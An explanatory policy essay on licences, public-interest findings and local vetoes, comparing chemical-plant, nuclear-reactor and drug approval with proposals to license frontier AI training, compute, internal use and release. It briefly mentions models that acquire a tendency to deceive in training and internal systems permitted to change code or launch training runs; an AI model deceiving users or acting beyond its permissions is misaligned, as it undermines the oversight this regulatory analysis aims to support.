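# Licences, public-interest findings and local vetoes for high-risk technologies, and whether they suit frontier AI

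## What a licence, a public-interest finding and a local veto are

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that would be unlawful without it. Governments require licences for activities such as driving a car, selling a new medicine and running a nuclear reactor, and may call them permits, approvals, authorisations or certificates. For some licences, the authority must first make a public-interest finding, a formal conclusion that the activity is good for society on balance. For some projects, a municipality, state or other host community also holds a local veto, the legal power to stop the activity on its territory.

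A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Deploying it means making it available for use inside the developer's company, to selected customers or to the public. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Congress for an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) recounts his proposal and opposes it. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that vetting before release should be mandatory because the most powerful models could help people mount sophisticated cyberattacks or develop bioweapons, while review in the United States remains voluntary.

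### The default that a licence reverses

People may ordinarily do anything the law does not forbid. A licensing statute reverses this for one activity, which nobody may do until an authority gives permission. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) gives the most exact definition of a licence, which it calls a permit. Whatever the document is called, it is a permit if it has six features: a statute confers the power to grant it, expressly or by implication; an administrative agency exercises that power; the agency has discretion; courts can review the result; the agency affirmatively grants permission; and the grant allows an act that the statute would otherwise prohibit.

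Licences fall between an exemption, where nobody needs permission, and a prohibition, where nobody can get it. Biber and Ruhl describe a range from general permits, at the end nearest exemption, to specific permits, at the end nearest prohibition. An agency issues a general permit in advance for a whole class of activity, which Biber and Ruhl call "permitted until prohibited", and anyone in the class may use it. Some general permits work by notice of intent, which means the operator tells the agency its plans and may proceed unless the agency moves to stop it. For a specific permit, the agency studies one applicant's project, and the activity stays "prohibited until permitted". Debates about licensing hazardous technology are nearly always about specific permits.

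A licence also carries duties. Brookings notes that England's Ale Houses Act of 1552 required licences for pubs in order to control "abuses and disorders". This made publicans responsible for how their customers behaved.

A licensing rule differs from the alternatives because it requires a company to get an authority's approval before it starts. Suppose a company wants to build a chlorine plant two kilometres upwind of a town of 20,000 people. Under a registration rule, it would send the authority its name, its address and a list of chemicals, and could start once the form was complete. A disclosure rule would require it to publish what it stores and what might go wrong, and would leave neighbours, insurers and customers to draw their own conclusions. If the law relied on liability alone, the company could build as it liked and would pay for the damage if a court later held it responsible.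 That prospect should make it careful, though less so if a bad accident would cost more than the company is worth. If inspectors had the power to shut a plant already running, they would have to notice the danger and justify the order while the chlorine was still in the tank.

Legal usage is looser than this. In the US *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs federal agencies generally, "license" covers registrations, charters and memberships as well as permits. Real systems also combine the tools. A licensed plant normally faces inspection and liability too, and the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, recommends in its *Licensing and Permitting* principles that governments tie licences to inspection and enforcement from the start.

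### Three findings about one chemical plant

Before it decides on the chlorine plant, the authority might have to answer any of three questions, and the answers can differ.

A safety finding is a formal conclusion that an activity's risks are acceptably low. Suppose the rules allow a plant at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing any given neighbour through a gas release. The plant passes if its engineers estimate the chance at one in three million and the authority has checked their work.

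A need finding is a formal conclusion that existing supply is not enough and the new activity is required. Four other plants in the region run at 60 per cent of capacity and no customer reports a shortage, so this plant fails the test even though it is safe. If two of the four had closed and the region's waterworks were bringing in chlorine by rail at great expense, the region would need the plant. The plant would still be unsafe if the company had cut costs by putting all its stock in one large tank, raising the yearly risk to one in 100,000.

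The public-interest finding addresses the broadest question, whether the activity is good for society on balance. It can cover jobs, tax revenue, the price of chlorine, the water drawn from the river, lorry traffic, the people who would live beside the hazard, and whether another site would do. A safe and needed plant could fail because the company's chosen site would displace 300 households when an empty one lies ten kilometres downstream. The finding could also favour a plant that isn't strictly needed, because its process uses half the electricity and would drive older, leakier works out of business.

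How the findings fit together depends on the statute. A legislature can set a minimum safety standard that a plant must meet, however many jobs or how much cheap chlorine it would provide. It can instead make safety one consideration among many, in which case the plant with the single large tank might get its licence because the waterworks urgently need chlorine. The findings also rest on different kinds of evidence. Engineers can estimate the chance of a leak, and economists can forecast demand, though with less confidence. Nobody can measure how many displaced households a given saving in electricity is worth, so an authority that makes public-interest findings has considerable discretion.

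A certificate of public convenience and necessity is a licence that an authority grants only if it finds that the public needs the proposed service or facility. It grew out of railway regulation. Glosser (2026), in *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment*, explains that US electric utilities that want to build new generation, or contract for it, must now submit their plans to a state commission for such a certificate.

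### From filing to revocation

The company first files an application with site plans, a hazard analysis, an emergency plan and proof that it can pay for a clean-up. In the European Union, *Directive 2006/123/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), which covers many service businesses, requires the authority to acknowledge an application as quickly as possible and to state the deadline for its decision and how the applicant can seek redress. The authority's staff then examine the evidence and ask for more. According to Biber and Ruhl, in specific permitting the two sides also negotiate toward terms both can accept, and the agency seeks public comment at various stages.

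Neighbours, the town or perhaps a rival chlorine maker may then object. In some systems they send letters. In others they can become parties to the case, known as intervenors, with rights close to those of a litigant. Glosser describes the utility commissions' proceedings as adversarial, with filings tested through discovery (the compulsory exchange of information) and testimony. For formal hearings before US federal agencies, the statute in the National Archives entitles a party to present evidence, rebut the other side's and cross-examine as far as a full disclosure of the facts requires. An agency deciding an application for a first licence may take the evidence in writing if this prejudices no party. The agency must base its decision only on the transcript, exhibits and filed papers, so it cannot properly rely on a private telephone call from a minister or a chief executive.

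The authority can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. Much of a licence's practical effect comes from its conditions. The chlorine plant might get its licence on condition that it splits its stock among four small tanks, installs gas sensors along the fence and reports every leak. The company may then appeal against a refusal or a burdensome condition, and the neighbours may appeal against a grant if the law gives them standing. The OECD principles call for independent and accessible appeal mechanisms.

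Many licences expire, which gives the authority a regular occasion to review them. Under US federal law, if the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal on time, the old licence stays in force until the agency has finally decided, so a plant does not have to close because the agency is slow. The OECD is wary of using expiry dates widely. It warns that they can create openings for corruption and weaken incentives to invest, and points out that an authority can usually require new precautions of a licence holder without making the whole licence lapse.

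Revoking a licence is harder than refusing one, at least in the United States. A federal agency must give the holder written notice of the facts and a chance to show or achieve compliance before it starts proceedings to withdraw a licence, under the provision in the National Archives. This duty does not apply if the holder acted wilfully or if public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. ATF's *Opportunity for compliance*, a rule of the US bureau that licenses explosives dealers, gives the holder 15 days to respond, with similar exceptions.

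### Who must prove the case, and what silence means

Evidence about a new hazard is often inconclusive, and the decision then depends on who has the burden of proof. If tests on the chlorine plant's valves are ambiguous, the company gets no licence if it must prove that the valves are safe, but the plant opens if the authority must prove that they are dangerous.

In formal US federal proceedings, the proponent of a rule or order bears the burden of proof unless a statute provides otherwise. An applicant for a licence is asking for an order, so the applicant bears the burden. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Burden of proof* (page last reviewed in 2018) places it on the applicant or other proponent unless the presiding officer orders otherwise. An agency that wants to shut a running plant bears the burden itself, because it is then the one asking for an order. This accounts for much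 of the practical difference between a licence and a power to stop, since ambiguous valve tests would keep a new plant from opening but would not be enough to shut one already running.

When someone objects to a licence, it can be unclear who bears the burden of proof. A neighbour who alleges a fault in the valves might have to prove it, or she might only have to raise it and leave the company to disprove it. Grandey (1974), in *Public Intervention in Administrative Licensing and the Burden of Proof*, complained that almost a century of administrative law had not settled the question. A statute for a new technology should ideally specify which rule applies.

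An authority may also fail to decide. US federal law sets no general deadline in days, but it requires a decision "within a reasonable time" and counts a failure to act as agency action, which the applicant can challenge in court. European systems attach more definite consequences to silence. ACA-Europe, an association of the EU's highest administrative courts, distinguishes a negative model, in which silence counts as refusal, from a positive one, in which it counts as approval, and reports that legal systems usually have both.

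Under the EU directive on services, an application is approved by default if the authority misses its deadline. The authority may extend the deadline once, with reasons, if the case is complex. This rule was heavily criticised during the legislative process. De Graaf and Hoogstra (2013) explain why in *Silence is Golden?*: lawmakers created the licence to protect some public interest, and tacit approval grants it without anyone having considered that interest or the rights of third parties. Tacit refusal keeps those protections and still gives the applicant a decision to challenge in court, but the applicant bears the whole burden of the authority's inaction.

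The directive addresses this with an exception for "overriding reasons relating to the public interest". De Graaf and Hoogstra point out that this may be circular, because the directive allows a licensing scheme only if overriding public reasons justify it, so a government could argue that every legitimate scheme qualifies for the exception. They cite a narrower reading by the German lawyer Markus Krajewski, under which the government must ask separately whether a check after the activity has begun could do the job and whether tacit approval would defeat the scheme's purpose. In practice, governments have tended to make exceptions. Spain made silence count as approval as a general rule in the 1990s, then added so many exceptions that silence more often meant refusal. Knowsley Council, an English local authority, says on its *Tacit consent* page that the rule excludes applications that could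 affect public safety, public health, animal welfare or the environment. The chlorine plant would be excluded on at least two of those grounds.

### The local veto

A town has a local veto over a plant if its refusal stops the project even when the national authority is satisfied on every count, rather than leaving the authority free to ignore the town or try to persuade it.

A local veto can take several forms. A town council may vote on whether to accept the plant. Residents may decide by referendum, in which case they don't have to give reasons, and nobody can negotiate the number of tanks once the ballot is printed. A state legislature may hold the power, which extends the decision to people who would share the tax revenue but live far from the gas. The least visible form is the refusal of a required certificate. For example, if the national licence cannot take effect until a state water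 agency certifies the plant's discharge into the river, the agency can block the plant by declining to certify it. An official who refuses a certificate usually has to do so on grounds listed in a statute, and a court can check whether she did.

A project that crosses borders can face several such refusals. Glosser notes that major new electricity transmission lines in the United States often need both state and federal approval, and that each state along a line's route reviews the costs and benefits within its own jurisdiction. A state commission that finds little benefit for its own residents may therefore hold up a line that would benefit the region as a whole, even though no statute calls its certificate a veto.

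Consultation is legally different from a veto. An authority that must consult has to hear the town, and perhaps answer its objections in writing, but it can then approve the plant anyway. Many vetoes are weaker than they appear because a higher authority can override the local refusal and let the activity go ahead. Preemption goes further because a law made at a higher level of government displaces the state or local law altogether, and it may do so before anyone has used the local power.

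### Two kinds of error

A licensing authority can err by approving something harmful, or by refusing or delaying something beneficial. A stricter test generally makes the first error less common and the second more common. Suppose ten chlorine plants apply and two of them would leak. An authority that demands near-certainty may reject both, along with three good plants, while a more lenient one may approve all eight good plants and one that would leak. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but collecting it takes time, and delaying a plant that should open is also a loss.

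The harm from wrongly granting a licence is easier to see than the harm from wrongly refusing or delaying one. A gas release has a date and a list of victims, while waterworks that overpay for chlorine for six years because an application sits in a queue will hardly make the news. Officials therefore have reason to err towards refusal or delay, and the OECD names risk aversion among the causes of excessive licensing. The authority never learns of some losses, because would-be competitors who look at the forms and give up don't appear in any record of refusals. The costs of finding out which permits are needed and assembling the papers are largely fixed, as Biber and Ruhl observe, so they weigh most on small firms, while a company that already holds a permit finds renewal easier.

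Licence holders can also put pressure on the authority that licenses them. In the Brookings commentary, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees more than three million radio spectrum licences, writes that broadcasters gradually got the public duties attached to their licences weakened or removed. The licences, in his account, came to protect the holders' business. This is one regulator's view of one industry, where licences share out a scarce resource, but it shows how an authority might be both lax with incumbents and closed to newcomers.

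Delay is the greater worry for AI. Sexton, who favours mandatory vetting, concedes that developers release frontier models on a timescale of months, while an agency such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. Which error an authority should risk depends largely on whether the damage can be repaired. A badly sited hotel can be demolished. The OECD accepts that permission should come first when nobody could undo the harm and inspectors could not catch it once the activity had started.

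## Choosing what needs a licence

A legislature that wants to require permission in advance must decide what needs a licence. It can license a site, as governments do when they let a company run a nuclear power station at a particular place. It can license a product design, as when a drug company must get each new medicine approved before selling it. It can license a company, as the European Union does with banks, and supervisors can take that licence away. It can license a use, as when a US hospital needs a licence to treat patients with radioactive material, whoever supplied it. It can also license a stage of work, as when the builder of an experimental aircraft in the United States needs a special certificate for test flights, long before anyone sells the design.

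The legislature must also set a threshold to exempt small or harmless cases. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and applies closer scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. For AI the usual quantity is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The choice of threshold is separate from the choice of what to license. For instance, a law could use the size of a model to select companies and then license each company as a whole.

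### From the computing cluster to the latest update

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered requiring a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one. Developers would keep the deployment licence by meeting safety standards. The paper warned that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk, but doubted that a deployment licence would be enough if models became capable of large-scale harm. Thieves can steal a model before its release, developers use models internally while still testing them, and a company might never release a model that it uses to produce something else. Later proposals differ largely in how early before release the licence requirement would start.

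The earliest practical point to require a licence is the computing cluster, which houses the specialised chips used for training. In an example from *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024), Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to deploy it. Conditions on the cluster, such as strong cybersecurity and checks on who rents the chips, could prevent the theft of a model or a large training run without the government's knowledge. They would do little about a model that is dangerous in itself, and a developer might avoid them by spreading its training over several smaller sites.

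*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief on US law by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a compute licence for data centres that run above 10^17 FLOP per second. Roughly a hundred Nvidia H100 chips reach that speed. At full speed, they would need more than three years to perform the 10^25 operations at which ControlAI's separate training licence begins, so the compute licence would cover many data centres too slow to train such a model in a useful time. A revoked US executive order set its reporting threshold a thousand times higher, at 10^20 FLOP per second, and added a test of networking speed, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

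*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) focuses on regulating training runs. Companies would first have to notify the government before starting a run above a compute threshold. Later they would also have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval, as companies already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Refusing approval would stop a dangerous model from being created, so nobody could steal or misuse it. Belfield expects the burden to be light because only a few companies can afford frontier runs, and they already plan them carefully.

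Belfield observes that developers often discover what a model can do only after training or even deployment, and concludes that governments should use compute, rather than capabilities, to decide what needs a licence. Officials approving a training run would also have to rely on plans and forecasts, because there would be no model to examine. He would therefore add tests during the run and, eventually, a further decision before release. A model's abilities can grow even after these checks. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points to models that reason for longer or make many attempts at a question, and to scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and a lasting memory.

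A company can use a newly trained model internally without outsiders noticing. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) report that developers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that internal systems may have permission to change code or launch further training runs. A licence for internal use could withhold those permissions until the company showed it could control the system. This might prevent damage to the company's network or the creation of an unsafe successor model, but it would come too late to stop a theft during training. Enforcement would also depend heavily on the company's honesty, since an internal system has no customers to complain about it and engineers may change it continuously.

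Current law is patchy on AI systems that companies use internally. Kwon and Casper read the EU's AI Act as suggesting that it applies when a company puts a system into service for its "own use", but *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the question as open. A bill in Congress would enforce its rules only when a system is released externally. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose a milder requirement than a licence. Developers would disclose information about their models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, some of it in private reports to regulators.

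A limited release goes to selected customers. A licence at this point could require the developer to vet them, keep logs and cut off anyone who misuses the model, and it would let the authority see how the model behaves before millions of people have it. These limits are easier to enforce if customers use the model through the developer's servers, where the developer can shut them out, than if they receive its weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMa model, and within a week, as Anderljung and colleagues recount, users had posted them on several websites.

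The same is true of a public release through a chatbot or an API, an interface that lets other companies' software call the model. A licence could prevent mass misuse by requiring safeguards before the public gets access, and the authority could later order the developer to withdraw the model. But licensing at this stage also misses more of the earlier risks than licensing at any other stage. In Smith's example, a rival country steals the model from a badly secured cluster before anyone applies to deploy it.

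Nobody can withdraw published weights. Anyone who downloads them can train the model further and remove its safeguards, so conditions on the developer have little effect after release. If the law should require prior permission where nobody could undo the harm, the case for licensing the release of weights is stronger than the case for licensing a public chatbot. A licence requirement would still not stop the spread of stolen weights or of weights that foreign developers publish. Refusing a licence also has drawbacks, because open models give small firms cheap access to AI and let academics study it.

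Developers also update models after release. Requiring a licence for updates could catch a jump in capability or a weakened safeguard, but few would want an authority to examine every minor adjustment. ControlAI proposes automatic approval for a version that is substantially similar to a licensed one and has no significant upgrade in capability, though someone must then judge what is significant. Under the EU rules, a provider must reassess a high-risk general-purpose model after a material change, and Kwon and Casper note that the provider decides which changes are material. A company could make twenty changes that are each immaterial but together produce a very different system.

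### The model, the company or the use

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should mainly regulate large developers as companies. They point out that some serious failures have little to do with any particular model. A developer might guard a powerful training method so poorly that a foreign state steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. An authority that licensed each model separately might also approve two that are dangerous only in combination. For example, one model might be able to act autonomously but lack secret information about biological weapons, while a much weaker model has that information.

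Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug makers. A medicine that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of what the firm does next, whereas a failure in a bank's procedures can make a sound product dangerous overnight. They argue that frontier AI is more like banking, since a widely used model needs constant monitoring against new attacks. The comparison is persuasive for a model that runs on the developer's servers, but published weights are more like the medicine because the developer can no longer do much about them.

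Supporters of regulating uses say it leaves developers free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that users can seldom detect a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training, and might be its first victims. They also think rules on use can be the more burdensome kind. They argue that under a 2025 Texas bill, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm would choose who saw the advertisement. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) compares AI to electricity, which governments regulate at the source as well as in the appliances that use it.

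ControlAI wants to license applications as well as training and compute. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need a licence for it and would have to declare the application's purpose and sector. ControlAI worries that a company might build a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval for only one narrow use. The declaration would help a medical or financial regulator find the products in its field. It would do less to stop a user from getting something harmful from a general assistant.

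A company licence would let the authority act against lax security before it compromised any particular model, but would not by itself require a review of each new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the rules for companies would require, which could range from disclosure to supervision as intense as that of nuclear plants. They suggest, among other things, that a company should disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability, whether or not it calls the result a new model. A legislature that wanted prior permission could make the company wait for approval before acting on the decision. This would avoid much of the argument over what counts as a new model, though people would still dispute what counts as a large gain.

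### Registration before licensing

Hadfield wants governments to learn more before they decide what to permit. In 2023, she and two colleagues first proposed that developers be required to register their most advanced models before deploying them in a country. A developer would report each model's size, the compute and data used to train it, the tests it had run, and what it knew of the model's capabilities and risks. It would not have to meet any safety standard, and the government would keep the reports confidential. The suggested threshold was just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. Hadfield argued that the government's knowledge ended at that point, without claiming that danger began there.

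Commercial buyers would help enforce the scheme because they would face penalties for using an unregistered model, much as employers do for hiring someone without checking their right to work. Software might check the registration each time a customer's program called the model. If a serious danger emerged, the government could suspend the registration, and sales would stop quickly. This makes the scheme much stronger than simply registering a chlorine plant, and close to one of Biber and Ruhl's general permits.

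But the government would have to find the danger and act on it while the model was already in use. That risk is reasonable where harm builds up slowly among paying customers, but not for published weights, because a criminal with a copy has no reason to check whether the model is registered. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check registration when it runs a downloaded model only for its own purposes.

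Hadfield notes that the United States has no registration regime for AI models. New York will soon have one for developers. Its RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Under the statutory text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the statement must include office addresses and, for a private company, the names of those who own 5 per cent or more. But Kwon and Casper observe that registering developers under the Act does not reveal which systems they run internally.

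### Compute, capability and money as thresholds

Regulators have mostly used training compute to decide which models to cover. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and New York's definition of a frontier model starts at 10^26. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that compute has the advantages of being a number and of letting an authority apply a threshold before anyone knows what the model can do. The exact threshold is harder to defend. Ball and Ramakrishnan know of no research showing that models become especially likely to cause catastrophe at 10^26. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares proposals for international agreements, finds one that would license or monitor training from 10^22 FLOP and two that would start at 10^25, a thousand times higher.

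OpenAI's o1-mini shows how a capable model can fall below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Released in September 2024, it beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it was almost certainly trained with less compute than that. It belonged to a family of models that give better answers when given more computing time per question, which the threshold does not count. Developers can also stay below the threshold by further training a smaller existing model, which Ansari lists among several known ways around it.

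A fixed compute threshold will eventually cover harmless models as well. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that rate, a model exactly on the threshold today would have a sixteenth of the frontier's compute in two years, and might be an ordinary commercial product. How to count compute is also open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or count compute twice when part of a training run fails and has to be repeated. No regime yet has an independent technical way to check the compute a developer reports.

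A capability threshold comes closer to what people fear, such as help with making a biological weapon. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use such thresholds in their safety policies. But if a law required a licence only once tests had shown that a model could, for example, guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, a developer could avoid the requirement by not running the tests. The threshold also could not apply to a training run that had not begun. An authority could address the first problem by requiring tests for every model above a low compute threshold and using the results to decide which models need a licence. Ansari similarly regards compute as useful for a first screening but insufficient alone.

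Revenue is easier to audit. California's SB 53 treats a frontier developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. But a start-up that had raised $3 billion, spent most of it on training and sold nothing would fall below that line, even if its model were as powerful as anyone's. California reduces this problem by applying some duties to every frontier developer. Smaller ones must also publish a transparency report, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains.

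Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute would cover that start-up because it applies to anyone who spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion in a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. It would also cover a company that spent $1.2 billion on a mediocre chatbot and, more seriously, miss a small laboratory that spent $5 million raising someone else's published model to expert level on pathogens. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier. They worry less about companies that split their spending among subsidiaries, since courts and regulators already know how to treat firms under common control as one.

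Any of these thresholds will need revision. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that a threshold written into law be able to change over time. It cites the early reliance on pre-training compute, the computing used in the first and once dominant phase of training, as a proxy that went wrong. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need changing less often than a compute threshold, because companies change more slowly than models. If the authority can itself change the threshold, it also decides who needs its permission, so the statute would have to specify what evidence the authority may act on.

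## Writing a safety finding: nuclear reactors and medicines

A law that requires a licence also has to specify what the authority must conclude before granting one. Reactor and drug regulators both make safety findings, but a nuclear regulator reasons mainly from an engineering analysis of a plant that nobody has built yet, while a drug regulator relies on trials in people.

### A reactor in Wyoming

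The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to license a reactor if doing so would be "inimical to the common defense and security" or to public health and safety. The NRC must also find that the plant will give the public adequate protection. The Act sets no numerical limits for either requirement. The NRC sets them in its regulations, including limits on radiation doses, and the applicant must show that its plant would meet them.

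A company can get a construction permit, build the plant and then apply for an operating licence, or it can apply at the outset for a combined licence that covers both steps. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) explains that a combined licence still leaves the company some risk, because the finished plant must pass a list of inspections and tests. The NRC can also order changes to any reactor if adequate protection requires them, or if their benefits justify the cost.

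TerraPower, a reactor developer, chose a construction permit for its 345-megawatt, sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. It applied in March 2024. The 14,000-page application followed years of meetings with the regulator, according to Power Magazine's *A Historic First* (2026). NRC staff began their formal review in May 2024, completed the environmental study in October 2025 and finished the safety evaluation that December. The commissioners then held the hearing that the law requires even when nobody objects, to decide whether the staff's review was good enough to support the necessary findings. NRC (2026) announced on 4 March that they had authorised the permit.

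The staff concluded that "no safety aspects" would preclude a permit (NRC, 2025). This is a modest finding, and the commissioners added in their order that the permit does not approve the design. TerraPower expects to finish building in February 2031. It must then submit a safety analysis of the plant as built, and the NRC must find reasonable assurance that the plant will operate safely. This two-step procedure lets a company start building an unfamiliar design at its own financial risk, while the NRC postpones the more demanding finding until it has a plant to inspect.

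NRC staff granted Kemmerer four exemptions from existing rules, covering fuel handling, the analysis of emergency cooling, the company's financial qualifications and the method of safety classification. TerraPower also worked out which accidents its plant must withstand using a newer method, which the industry developed and the NRC endorsed in 2020. The staff could then question both the choice of accidents and the plant's response to them. Much of the safety case depended on the reactor's physical properties. For example, the sodium coolant is at low pressure, so a leak would have no force behind it to scatter radioactive material.

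### Faster reviews, and what they cost

Most of the cost of a safety finding falls on the applicant before the regulator decides anything. Canary Media's *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval* reports that NuScale, which designs small reactors, said in 2020 that it had spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of labour compiling the information for its application to certify a design. The NRC finished its review that August, within the planned 42 months. The NRC says its staff have spent an average of 179,395 hours on each design certification. At the agency's 2024 rate of $317 an hour, that is about $57 million, roughly a ninth of what NuScale spent. NRC's *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015) likewise attributes most of an $800 million estimate for another project to developing and testing the design. A careful company would have to do some of this work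 even if it needed no licence.

Congress tried to speed up reviews with the ADVANCE Act of 2024. The NRC has since added enabling nuclear technology to its mission statement and lowered its hourly rate for advanced reactors. The NRC reports that the Kemmerer review took 18 months instead of the planned 27, and that the review of a later NuScale design took 22 instead of 24. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, told Power Magazine that this vindicated the change of mission. But the Kemmerer review began before the Act passed. Also in 2024, the NRC reviewed Kairos Power's second test-reactor project with a reported 60 per cent fewer staff resources than the first, because it could reuse what it had learned. Familiarity and better-organised reviews may therefore explain much of the improvement. The 18 months also cover only the technical review, and the commissioners' decision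 on Kemmerer came about 22 months after the formal review began.

President Trump's Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, set deadlines of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and 12 months for decisions on keeping existing ones running. To back these deadlines, it capped the hourly fees the NRC can recover. It also required the agency to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. A year later the NRC had completed five of 27 planned rules, according to Power Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). It had also finished its fastest renewal of an operating licence, in under 12 months. It sped up renewals partly by using a shorter environmental review, which doesn't include a draft for public comment.

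Some of the new rules should make reviews easier without weakening the safety finding. In March 2026 the NRC finalised Part 53, which applies to any type of reactor, so unusual designs no longer need exemptions from rules written for water-cooled reactors. An earlier Act of Congress had required this rule. In October the NRC let applicants reuse test data from demonstration reactors built by the Energy and Defense Departments. Critics feared that some of the data would be classified and escape civilian scrutiny, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The NRC replied that it would still review each application independently.

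The hearing rules changed too. For cases announced from 3 December 2026, the NRC expects even the most complex contested proceedings to finish within about 11 to 13.5 months. Objectors must identify the legal requirement they think the applicant has failed to meet, but the NRC dropped a plan to make them argue the merits before it would agree to hear them (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). The full rewrite of the NRC's rules has missed its November 2026 deadline, and the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said it would continue well into 2027 (Murphy, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026).

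Nobody can yet tell whether the faster reviews are as reliable as the slower ones, since Kemmerer will not run before 2031, but there are some reasons for concern. An NRC commissioner told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most experienced people. In November the NRC published a rule that would limit its independent committee of reactor safety experts to the reviews the law requires, with a focus on "novel or noteworthy" issues, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, argues that Trump's orders have compromised the NRC's independence by requiring White House approval for its rule changes. Nieh rejects this and says the agency will take longer than 18 months if safety requires it.

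The order also presses the NRC to consider economic and national-security benefits alongside safety. If those benefits could make up for a weaker safety case, its decision would be closer to a public-interest finding.

### A medicine, tested in stages

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine in the United States. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this "approval regulation", in which the regulator requires a company to run tests and uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed.

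After testing a promising molecule on animals, a company must register it with the FDA as an investigational drug before studying it in people. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity, generally in people without the disease. Phase II and III trials test safety and effectiveness in patients. The company then submits a very large file of results and manufacturing data to the FDA, which decides whether the company may market the drug.

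Since 1962 the company has had to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe. The statute requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled investigations. In a controlled trial, researchers compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't, to distinguish the drug's effects from the ordinary course of the disease.

To decide whether a drug is safe, the FDA weighs its benefits against its risks for a particular use and group of patients. A drug that sometimes damages the heart might be acceptable for an otherwise fatal cancer, but not for headaches. The NRC's minimum standard of adequate protection is stricter in this respect, because a region's need for electricity does not lower it.

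The trials produce evidence that nobody would otherwise have. Carpenter and Ezell explain that the regulator usually wants more proof than a company would need to launch a product on its own judgement, so the power to refuse makes companies test more. That power also lets the regulator influence how they test. A company that hopes to sell more drugs also has a reason to behave well, because a good reputation with the FDA can make later approvals faster and more likely.

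Running the trials in stages limits harm while researchers gather this evidence. They learn what dose people can tolerate before they give the drug to many patients, and they can stop if an early trial goes badly. The regulator follows the trials on roughly the same schedule as the company, which makes a bad result harder to hide. But Carpenter and Ezell note that companies leave many pivotal trials unreported.

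Even good trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, instead of the outcome that matters, such as survival. In some fields the FDA now approves most or all new drugs on surrogate endpoints. This gives an answer sooner, but the answer is useful only if the surrogate predicts the real outcome. Researchers can check this later by following patients.

The company's duties continue after approval. The FDA can require further trials, collect reports of side effects, change the label or withdraw the drug. These duties are harder to enforce than the original requirement to test. One study that Carpenter and Ezell cite looked at drugs the FDA had approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. A legislature should therefore be wary of putting off essential evidence until after the licence, when the company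 has less reason to produce it.

### Frontier AI against the same conditions

These safety findings depend on agreed measures of harm, on tests that predict how the product will behave in use, and on a product that stays much the same after approval. Carpenter and Ezell argue that frontier AI meets these conditions poorly, at least for now.

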